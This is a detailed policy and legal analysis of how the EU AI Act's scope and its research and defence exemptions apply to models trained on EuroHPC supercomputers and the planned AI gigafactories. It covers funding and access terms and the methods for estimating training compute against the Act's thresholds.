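# The EU AI Act's research and national-security exemptions for models trained on EuroHPC supercomputers and AI gigafactories

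## The AI Act and Europe's public AI computers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks and which other developers can build into their products. The Union also helps buy the supercomputers on which Europeans train such models, through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that pools money from the Union and participating states. The Act excludes some scientific research and some defence and national-security work, and many users of a public supercomputer could plausibly claim one of these exclusions.

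Suppose three users get time on the same machine, whose chips EU money helped to buy. A consortium of universities trains a large language model, publishes papers about it and puts the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) online for anyone to download. A defence ministry trains a model of similar size only for its own analysts. An EU institution trains a third to help its staff draft and translate documents. Which of these users must answer to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models?

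Whether the AI Act applies to someone using a public AI computer depends on what the user made, what they then did with it and why, rather than on the computer itself. Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, contains no test of who paid for the computer. Being a public body does not by itself exempt a user either. The European Commission describes the Act as covering both public and private actors, and the legal definition of a provider (roughly, whoever develops a model and releases it under its own name) expressly includes public authorities and agencies.

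### Systems and models

The Act contains two sets of rules, and much of the difficulty comes from the gap between them. The larger set governs AI systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The smaller set governs general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into other products.

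A model is a component of an AI system. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, quoting the Act's recital 97, explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The universities' downloadable weights are a model. If a hospital connects them to a chat window and a patient database, it has built a system, and the rules for systems apply to that system separately. One organisation can easily have both, as the EU institution would if it trained a model and then gave its staff a drafting tool that runs on it.

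The Act's duties for AI systems depend on how the systems are used. It bans a few practices, puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applicants, and requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. By one estimate from the time of the original proposal, 85% of systems would face no requirements. The duties for general-purpose models apply regardless of use. Providers must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source releases. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class based on the amount of computation used to train it.

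Supervision follows the same division. National authorities oversee most systems, while the AI Office oversees models and a limited group of systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, oversees systems that EU institutions use and can fine those institutions. The Act gives it this role for "AI systems" without mentioning models. Under the Act, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. If an EU institution released a general-purpose model, the model's supervisor would therefore seem to be the Commission, which may have funded the training or even run it.

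The Act applies to providers who place an AI system on the market or put it into service, which includes supplying it for their own use. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market. A ministry that keeps its model in-house may therefore have a model that the Act doesn't cover at all and a system that the Act would cover if there were no exclusion.

All this assumes that one can tell a model from a system. The difference is clear between a file of weights and a finished hiring tool, but it is harder to see when users can reach a model only through a remote connection, with filters and standing instructions that the developer changes every week. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a paper that examines existing definitions and proposes new ones, argues that terms coined for earlier machine learning fit today's large language models badly, even though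 laws such as the AI Act assign different obligations to providers of models and providers of systems.

### What Article 2 leaves out

The exclusions are scattered through Article 2, and their wording is not uniform. These are the ones that bear on models from public supercomputers:

| Provision | What it leaves outside the Act | Products named |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(3), first subparagraph | Areas outside EU law; member states' powers over national security | None |
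| Article 2(3), second and third subparagraphs | Exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes | AI systems |
| Article 2(6) | Products developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development | AI systems and AI models, with their output |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before release | AI systems and AI models |
| Article 2(12) | Free and open-source releases, with exceptions | AI systems |

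An exclusion worded for systems may not cover models, as the open-source row shows. Article 2(12) covers only systems, so an open licence does not take the universities' weights outside the Act. The provider of an open-source model gets the narrower relief in the Act's rules for models instead.

The same reading narrows the military exclusion. The second subparagraph of Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI *systems* placed on the market exclusively for defence purposes. If a company trained a general-purpose model and offered it for sale only to armed forces, a targeting aid built on the model would be excluded, but it is debatable whether the model itself would be.

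The argument for reading "systems" literally is that the drafters evidently knew how to include models, since they did so in paragraphs 6 and 8. The Commission's summary of the Act also describes the exemption for pre-release research as covering systems and models, and the military one as covering systems. But it would be odd for a legislature to exempt a piece of military software and regulate the component inside it. The first subparagraph gives some models another route to exemption, because its protection of national-security powers is not tied to any type of product. That helps a ministry more than a company, although the subparagraph extends to any type of entity that a member state entrusts with national-security tasks.

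In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU amended the Act with the stated aim of simplifying it, but they did not clarify the research and defence exclusions, which keep their 2024 wording. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, rewrote two paragraphs of Article 2 and added a third, all on other subjects. The Omnibus was mostly about high-risk systems, so the unchanged wording is limited evidence that legislators were satisfied with the exclusions.

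### When the duties began

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the general provisions, including the definitions, began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the duties on providers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers that include demanding information and imposing fines.

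Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, generally until 2 August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's client note. The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, but did not change the dates for models.

The extra time depends on when a model was released, not when it was trained. If the universities trained their model in 2024 and put it online in June 2025, they have until August 2027 to comply. If they spent the summer on further testing and released it in September 2025, the duties applied from the first day and the Commission can now enforce them. Academic projects often release a model late, after the paper is written and the partners have agreed on a licence, so some could lose the extra time without expecting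 to.

### EuroHPC and its machines

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking was set up in 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. It is a legal entity separate from the Commission, although the Commission sits on its governing board. According to Ducznal's *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure*, the other seats belong to 37 participating states and three private members. The Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers, places them with national computing centres (the "hosting entities") that run them day to day, and allocates part of the computing time through open calls. By December 2025 it had procured twelve machines (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

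The largest is JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany. It is Europe's first exascale computer, meaning it can perform about 10^18 calculations a second. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers* lists it as fifth in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest machines. LUMI, in Kajaani, Finland, is eleventh. Leonardo, in Bologna, is thirteenth and has 13,824 graphics processors, the type of chip on which developers train most large models. The accelerated part of MareNostrum 5, in Barcelona, is eighteenth. A second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, is due in France.

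Scientists have used these computers for work such as climate simulation and materials research, and language models are a fairly recent use. Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, counted 2,334 projects totalling about 145 million node hours (a node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer). The two strategic applications she listed were Destination Earth, the EU's digital replica of the planet, and training European large language models.

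The legal basis for that second activity dates from June 2024, when the Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2024/1732, amending the law that governs EuroHPC. According to the preamble of the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024), the existing rules did not allow the Joint Undertaking to offer computing power and services tailored to large-scale AI training. The amendment gave EuroHPC the new objective of developing and operating "AI factories". An AI factory combines an AI supercomputer, or the AI part of an existing one, with a data centre and staff who help users train and test their models.

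The Joint Undertaking can now buy "AI-optimised" supercomputers, which it owns outright, with the Union paying up to half of the purchase and running costs. It can also upgrade older machines, and it can accept an existing host as an AI factory if the host's computer is powerful enough to train large general-purpose models. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* now lists 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas". In January 2026, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) added a legal basis for much larger AI gigafactories, on the ground that even the most advanced AI factories would be able to develop "mainly middle-range AI models".

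The 2024 amendment defines an AI-optimised supercomputer as one "designed primarily for training large scale, general-purpose" models and emerging AI applications, and it reserves dedicated access for start-ups and small companies. The AI Act's model rules cover large general-purpose models, and start-ups generally train models to sell something. Using one of these machines therefore does not by itself show that a model was trained for research.

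Only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with Union values are eligible for computing time. The amendment does not define that phrase. Its preamble mentions the AI Act, which entered into force within a month of the amendment, but its operative articles do not. A successful application is therefore no evidence that the resulting model meets the Act's requirements or is exempt from them.

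### The order of the tests

For any model trained on one of these machines, it makes sense to take the questions in this order:

1. **Who paid for the computing time, and on what terms?** This does not decide whether the Act applies, but access conditions can limit what the user may do, and they show which public bodies have a stake in the model.
2. **How much computation did the training take?** The amount helps to show whether the model counts as general-purpose at all, and whether it belongs to the most capable class.
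3. **Who is the provider, and has that provider placed the model on the EU market?** The universities may struggle with the first half of this question and the ministry may escape on the second.
4. **Does a research exemption apply?** The universities will want to say yes, and their public download is the obvious difficulty.
5. **Does the defence and national-security exclusion apply?** If the ministry relies on it, there is a separate question of whether the funding rules allowed defence work on the machine.
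6. **If the model is covered, what can the AI Office demand?** For the EU institution one also has to ask how the Commission can supervise a model that the Union itself funded, owns or trained.

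## Who pays for the compute and who may use it

Public funding gives the EU less control over a gigafactory than over an AI-optimised supercomputer, which EuroHPC owns outright. At a gigafactory, the EU will be one customer of a largely private business, and most of the chips will be available to any paying customer. A company could train a model there without using any publicly funded compute time.

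### From InvestAI to the July 2026 call

The gigafactory plan began with InvestAI, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in February 2025. InvestAI aimed to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The Commission hoped to attract most of the €200 billion from private investors.

On 9 April 2025 the Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, a strategy for making Europe a leader in AI. In the preamble to the January 2026 amendment, the Council of the EU describes infrastructure for training advanced models as a core pillar of that plan. After publishing the plan, the Commission asked companies and governments whether they were interested in building a gigafactory, and received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. In September 2025 von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming" in a speech quoted in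 *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from the digital-policy think tank Open Future. The EU later raised the number of sites it would support to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

The legal basis for AI gigafactories came only with the January 2026 amendment, which inserted Article 12b into EuroHPC's founding regulation. According to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* (2026), the amendment took effect on 20 January and the call for bids was due in the first quarter of the year. The call was delayed, and in mid-June EuroHPC was still briefing companies on terms that EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) labelled "preliminary and non-binding".

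The call finally opened on 30 July 2026, offering contracts for up to four medium-sized gigafactories ("Lot 1") and up to three large ones ("Lot 2"). Bidders originally had until 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives the current deadlines as 3 December 2026 for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium ones. EuroHPC announced the extension to February on 5 November, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments.

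Bidding has closed for the large sites but is still open for the medium sites, and EuroHPC has not yet chosen a winner in either group. In November, Stan (2026) reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton had teamed up to bid.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) forecast a selection in early 2027 and operations within 18 months of selection. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target. That date now looks optimistic for the medium sites, because EuroHPC will not have their bids until February. Until the gigafactories open, anyone who wants publicly funded time for a large training run has to use the existing supercomputers and AI factories.

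### Money committed and money hoped for

Press reports give very different sums for the AI gigafactory call. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) puts it at €30 billion, of which only about €1 billion was committed. Telecompaper led with €10 billion, while Le Monde Informatique reported in *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* that the EU would invest €5 billion.

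The Commission hopes the AI gigafactories will attract €30 billion in total. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) splits this into up to €10 billion of EU and national money and another €20 billion of private investment. The EU would provide half of the public money, €5 billion, but Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the only firm EU commitment is around €1 billion.

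EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) show how the Union's share is calculated. They measure a site's size in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. JUPITER has an estimated 24,000.

| | Each medium site | Each large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Union money, phase 1 (firm) | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
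| Minimum size, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Further Union money, phase 2 (indicative) | up to €400 million | up to €800 million | up to €4 billion |

The firm money therefore supports medium sites that start out about as large as JUPITER. The phase 2 expansion would make them gigafactories in the legal sense, but the Union cannot yet promise to pay for it. The €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which member states have yet to agree, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. Each consortium must also have met its obligations under the contract.

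Even €5 billion may overstate what the Union will eventually spend. The law limits its contribution to 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, so that infrastructure would have to cost about €5.9 billion for a large site to receive the full €1 billion across both phases. The specifications give an estimated total investment of "at least EUR 4–5 billion" per gigafactory. Unless the large sites cost considerably more than that, the cap will keep the Union's payments below €5 billion.

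National money is even less certain. Participating states must at least match the Union's contribution, and eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly. But signing does not mean a state has budgeted the money, as the February extension shows. Le Monde Informatique reported that France planned to contribute €100 million, which is what the Union offers one medium site in phase 1. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, written before the call opened, explain that a state owes nothing if its territory gets no gigafactory, although it may choose to support a site elsewhere.

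The Union starts paying for computing time only once a gigafactory is ready to operate, and its payments run for five years. The consortium has to finance the building, the chips and the running costs itself. Having a public customer committed in advance should make it easier to borrow, and EuroHPC JU also expects bidders to count on possible support from InvestAI and the European Investment Bank. This support could give the Union a financial interest in a gigafactory beyond the computing time it buys.

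### What a share of up to 17% buys

Under Article 12b, the Union can either pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure or commit in advance to buying access time of equivalent value. The capital cost includes the chips, storage, internal network, cooling and basic software, but not the building or site preparation, which the consortium must cover.

Under the capital-cost option, EuroHPC would own the corresponding part of the computing infrastructure for at least five years. If ownership then passed to the consortium, the Union would receive the remaining value as further computing time. The July call uses the purchase option. The specifications describe the public authorities as an "anchor customer", meaning a large early buyer whose commitment reassures investors. The Union would therefore buy a service at these seven sites, and the call itself would not give it a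 share of the chips.

The ownership option could still matter if a selected AI factory grows into a gigafactory, as Article 12b allows, because EuroHPC may already own machines there. In that case, the Union's earlier support counts towards its 17%.

Each public funder's access time is proportional to what it has paid. If the Union paid for 17% of a medium site's infrastructure in phase 1 and the host state matched it, each could use roughly 4,250 H100-equivalents, leaving 16,500 for private customers. When the Union buys time instead, its share depends on the hourly price. That price must presumably cover electricity, staff and the building as well as the chips, so spending the equivalent of 17% of the computing equipment's cost would probably buy less than 17% of the hours. EuroHPC hopes to narrow this gap by asking bidders for the discounts that large, long-term customers usually get.

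Nor is all of this time meant for training models. The EuroHPC JU specifications divide the services into three layers:

- **Layer 1** gives expert users direct access to the hardware.
- **Layer 2** adds ready-made software environments in which developers can build, train and adapt models.
- **Layer 3** offers finished services, such as access to models that the gigafactory already hosts.

In the first contracts, Layer 3 gets half of the public compute time at medium sites and 40% at large ones, with some room for adjustment. A town hall that uses a hosted model to summarise letters would count as a user of the gigafactory even though it had not trained a model.

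A large training run also needs thousands of chips at the same time, and an entitlement to a given number of hours does not guarantee that. Under the specifications, the consortium must only make "best efforts" to provide a single, undivided allocation for exceptionally heavy work, such as training large foundation models, when the public authorities require it. The allocation is subject to mutual agreement and has to fit alongside the work of commercial customers. A public project could therefore have enough hours and still wait a long time for the block of chips it needs. Anyone planning to train a very large model on public time would want a firmer commitment in the contract.

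### Who may use the Union's time

The regulation has separate access rules for EuroHPC's supercomputers and for gigafactories. For the supercomputers, the general rule is in Article 16, which the January amendment reworded. Public and private users may both apply. Except on "industrial-grade" machines, which EuroHPC builds mainly for companies, use must be "primarily" for one of the following:

- research and innovation under public funding programmes;
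- public-sector applications;
- private innovation by small and medium-sized companies, start-ups and scale-ups, where appropriate.

Article 16 names public-sector applications and private innovation alongside research, so the common summary that EuroHPC machines are for research is too narrow. A ministry that wants an AI tool for processing permits has a public-sector application, and a start-up developing a product to sell is engaged in private innovation. The word "primarily" also leaves some room for other uses, since it describes how the machines are used in general and does not set a test that every project must pass.

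For gigafactories, Article 12b leaves the detailed conditions to EuroHPC's Governing Board but fixes some minimum terms. Users of the Union's time must live, be established or be located in a member state or in a country associated with one of three EU programmes: Horizon Europe (research), Digital Europe (digital technology) or the Connecting Europe Facility (infrastructure). Access is free for:

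- users from entities governed by public law;
- industrial users whose applications relate to research and innovation funded by one of those programmes, or who hold a Seal of Excellence, a quality label for good proposals that missed out on funding;
- small and medium-sized companies and scale-ups, for their private innovation activities.

Public bodies do not have to do research to get free access. Public universities, ministries and EU institutions all seem to qualify simply as public bodies, although a defence ministry might face other limits on what the money can support. A large company needs a link to an EU-funded project or the Seal, but a small company can use the machine free of charge to develop something entirely commercial. Free access is therefore poor evidence that a model is a research model.

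Research and innovation projects funded by the Union do get one advantage, because the board must reserve resources for them, with guaranteed availability and priority in scheduling. The board must also monitor how the Union's time is divided among different types of user and correct any significant imbalance between what they ask for and what they get, such as start-ups taking most of the hours while universities wait.

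Article 12b(14) adds two categories for which the board is to write specific rules, but defines neither: activities that are "strategic for the Union" and activities "related to security". A model for translating EU legislation might be strategic, and a model for finding weaknesses in power-grid software might be related to security. These rules are for distributing computing time, and "security" here is much broader than the national-security exclusion in the AI Act, so a project could get time under the security rules and still be fully subject to the Act.

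### Four routes to a model

Developers can get computing time to train a model on these machines in four ways. The terms differ enough that readers learn rather little from the phrase "trained on a EuroHPC computer".

| Route | Who grants the time | Who pays for it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research allocation | EuroHPC | Mostly the Union | The project must fit the access rules |
| Competition award | EuroHPC, after a Union-wide open competition | The Union, perhaps with extra time from member states | The developer must make the model widely available |
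| Member state's share | The state | The state | Whatever the state requires, within its agreement with EuroHPC |
| Commercial capacity | The gigafactory, or a company renting capacity from it | The customer | Payment and screening |

**A research allocation** is the usual way to get time on the existing supercomputers. Users apply through EuroHPC's access calls, which EuroHPC JU says support scientific research and applications with industrial or societal impact. The consortium of universities from the opening example would naturally start here. Its application would describe a research purpose, and could later serve as evidence of what the partners intended when they trained the model, but it would be much weaker evidence of what they did with the weights afterwards.

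**Competition awards** go to what Article 12b(11) calls "open-frontier AI models that are major drivers of innovation". EuroHPC may give the selected projects free access to the Union's computing time at AI factories as well as gigafactories, so the awards do not have to wait for the new gigafactories. Member states may add time of their own. The Council of the EU did not define "open-frontier", which leaves EuroHPC to decide how capable a model must be and what counts as open. It is unclear, for example, whether a model would qualify if its developer published the weights but kept the training data secret.

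Whatever "open" means, the winner's model "shall be made widely available" to public authorities across Europe and to the scientific and business communities. This is the only route on which the funding rules require a release, and they do not require a research purpose. A company that won the competition could hardly argue afterwards that its model was never meant to be released.

The access conditions in Article 12b(15) apply to the Union's share of the time, not to a member state's. The agreement between the state and EuroHPC covers matters such as the amount of time, the schedule, payment and audits. Within those limits, the state can apparently choose its own users and priorities. It could give the time to a national language-model project, or to a ministry that wants a model for its own analysts. States that host no gigafactory can also buy time through separate contracts with the selected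 sites.

A state can also give some of its time to EuroHPC. The hours then become Union time, and EuroHPC must use them primarily for the research or innovation activities of start-ups and small companies. The legal conditions therefore depend on which share the hours come from, and two projects on the same machine may be subject to different conditions. Working out the terms that applied to a particular model would require seeing the allocation decision, not just knowing which machine was used.

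**Commercial capacity** is everything the public funders have not bought, which at a gigafactory will probably be most of the machine. Customers need no research purpose and do not have to share their results. The EuroHPC JU specifications allow the consortium to sell large blocks of capacity to "anchor customers", including global cloud companies (hyperscalers), which can then sell services to their own users. These companies may keep operational control over their part and need not meet all of the conditions on European control that apply to the rest of the site.

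Public oversight extends beyond the publicly funded share, because the gigafactory must screen requests for access to its entire capacity, including the parts that cloud companies resell. If an access agreement with an entity from outside the EU might raise concerns about the Union's strategic interests or security, a public governance body that includes the Commission and the funding states must approve it first. An American AI developer renting chips through a cloud company could therefore face a security check. This check covers who the customer is and where it comes from, but does not assess the model.

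Developers can combine these routes for one model. The universities might train a first version on a research allocation, and a spin-off company might then adapt it on rented chips at a gigafactory. A national project might instead use its government's share for most of the training and win an award for the rest. The conditions on each block of computing time would apply to the work done with it, and some, such as the release condition, could also affect what happens to the finished model. The AI Act has no rule for dividing a model according to who paid for which hours.

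### Whether the terms require compliance with the AI Act

The Commission has presented gigafactories as places where AI will follow European rules. In its January notice, it promised access to computing power "while ensuring compliance with European values, data protection standards and AI governance frameworks". The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform went further, saying that technologies developed in the gigafactories will follow EU standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics. These statements might lead readers to expect a matching duty for users in the law or in the call.

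The January amendment mentions the AI Act in its preamble as background, but Article 12b does not make compliance with the Act a condition of access. EuroHPC must sign a hosting agreement with each consortium that covers ownership, finance, user eligibility and the protection of the Union's strategic interests, but the agreement need not cover the safety of the models that users train.

The EuroHPC JU's call specifications require consortia to implement "the AIGF project", meaning the gigafactory, in compliance with the AI Act and EU data-protection law. The criteria for scoring bids also include compliance with these laws, under headings such as data governance, cybersecurity and the software that runs the site. This duty covers the consortium's own facility and services, and the minimum requirements for gigafactories do not extend it to models that customers train.

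This distinction matters at Layer 3, where a consortium that offers its own chatbot to public administrations would be supplying an AI system and would have to consider its own duties under the Act. Under the specifications, Layer 3 should also include safety filters and auditing tools that help customers comply. If a start-up only rents chips and trains a model on them, the consortium has no evident responsibility for whether the start-up documents its training data.

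More specific duties could still appear in the contracts with the consortia or in the Governing Board's access conditions. The board could set a clearer condition for gigafactories than the undefined "trustworthy and ethical" one for AI factories. For instance, it could ask every applicant to state whether it expects to release a general-purpose model and who the provider would be.

A clause requiring every user to comply with the AI Act would have limited effect. The Act already binds the providers it covers, whether or not their contract mentions it, and an exempt provider could comply with the clause without doing anything. The clause would, however, give EuroHPC a contractual remedy, such as cutting off access, which might be quicker than a regulatory investigation. To cover models outside the Act, the funders would need to set their own safety conditions for computing time, such as testing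 before release or secure storage of the weights.

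## Estimating training compute against the Act's thresholds

EuroHPC awards computing time in chip-hours or node-hours, but the AI Act measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications used to train a model. The Commission will usually treat a model that produces text, speech, images or video as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A hundred modern chips can reach the lower threshold in about a month, so most serious language-model projects on a public supercomputer will pass it. Reaching the upper threshold would take all of JUPITER about 12 days.

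### The lower threshold

The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the Act itself. The Act's definition refers only to "significant generality" and a wide range of tasks, so the Commission tried to give developers something they can measure. Under the guidelines, a model should count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text (including computer code) or audio, or turn text into images or video.

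The 10^23 FLOP test is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech meets it, but under the guidelines such a model is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The guidelines also exclude weather models from the definition. Many EuroHPC users simulate climate or physical systems, and their models stay outside the rules for general-purpose models, including the 10^25 FLOP presumption, however much compute they use. Conversely, an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose with less than 10^23 FLOP.

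The European Commission's short summary, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), omits the word "indicative", which makes the compute threshold look like a fixed rule. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that ignores the threshold is taking a risk.

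Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP and raised it after a public consultation. The draft had relied on several example models below 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and non-profits had trained these for research only, and the Commission decided that they were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The higher threshold therefore spares many small academic models without anyone having to prove a research purpose, but it does not help universities that train larger models.

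### The upper threshold

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider may contest this presumption because compute is a proxy for what the model can do.

Article 51 still gave this figure in September 2026, after the AI Omnibus had taken effect. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU did not change Articles 51 to 55 when they adopted the Omnibus, and they kept the Commission's power to change the threshold by "delegated act". A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself. It takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either of them can extend that period by another three months.

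Pressure to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold has lasted for more than a year. In July 2025 France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. LexisNexis (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

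A public project planning a very large training run has to use the Act's current threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, although that threshold could rise before a gigafactory opens in 2028.

### Which computation counts

For the lower threshold, developers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For the upper threshold, they need the cumulative total, which the European Commission says should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

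| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the model | Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Earlier training of any weights that the developer merges in or starts from | Training a "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate |
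| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Some of these rules particularly help public projects. A university team that uses a third of its allocation on small trial runs can leave those runs out of its compute total. The literal wording of the rule on synthetic data would also let a consortium reduce its total by publishing the data it generated, although the Commission's stated reason for the rule is only that developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text.

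Providers may choose their own estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. They should document their assumptions. With that margin, a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used slightly more than 10^25. A provider whose estimate is below the 10^25 threshold does not have to notify the Commission, but under the guidelines it should keep monitoring its compute during and after training.

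### Estimating from the hardware

One method starts from the chips:

**C = N × L × H × U**

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieve. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

The guidelines put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second, or roughly 10^15. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. The table shows how long that takes with different numbers of H100-class chips.

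| Chips in use | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (a large gigafactory after expansion) | 4 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 24,000 (about the size of JUPITER) | 16 days | 12 days | 10 days |
| 17,000 (17% of 100,000) | 23 days | 17 days | 14 days |
| 4,250 (17% of a medium site at opening) | 92 days | 69 days | 55 days |
| 400 | 2.7 years | 2 years | 1.6 years |

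The chip counts are reasonable but approximate. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a draft of the gigafactory amendment, compared sites with more than 100,000 advanced chips to the 25,000 in the largest AI factory. The 25,000 figure is close to the 24,000 H100-equivalents that EuroHPC attributes to JUPITER. The 17,000 figure is the likely maximum for the Union's share.

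Few users will get a whole machine, so the bottom rows are more realistic. EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages, was trained on 400 H100s, too few to reach 10^25 FLOP in a practical amount of time. Even the Union's full share of a medium gigafactory would need 69 days, running nothing else. Half of the public time at those sites is to go to finished services such as hosted models, which would double the time to about 138 days. A project that could combine the Union's share with an equal national share would bring it back down to 69 days.

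When an allocation changes during a project, the European Commission applies the formula to each period and adds the results. Suppose a consortium trains a model on 5,000 H100s for 30 days and then on 10,000 for another 20. That makes 3.6 million plus 4.8 million chip-hours, or about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Neither period alone reaches the threshold, but their total exceeds it.

The estimate also depends on the chip's peak speed. Leonardo has 13,824 older Nvidia A100 chips, and an example in the guidelines uses 300 trillion FLOP per second for that model. At that speed, the whole machine would need about 70 days to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, although it has more than half as many chips as JUPITER.

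Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. The 989 trillion figure is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can perform roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A team that trains in 8-bit at the same utilisation would therefore reach the threshold in about half the time.

Utilisation is the weakest part of the estimate. Monitoring software may show that a chip was busy 90% of the time, but not how close it came to its peak speed while busy. Some of the chip's work may also be repeated calculation that the developer need not count. Using the 90% figure in the formula could easily double the estimate.

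### Estimating from the model

The other method ignores the machine and counts the operations that the model requires. For many large language models the guidelines use a simple approximation:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments developers split text into before training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

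Two of the guidelines' anonymous examples show why the Commission preferred compute to a parameter count. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the lower threshold. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, above it. The Act's preamble suggests a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and using that as the test would have reversed the two results.

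Repeated text counts each time the model trains on it. In another example, the developer made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, so the formula uses about 10 trillion tokens. This matters for smaller European languages, where developers may not have enough text and have to reuse it.

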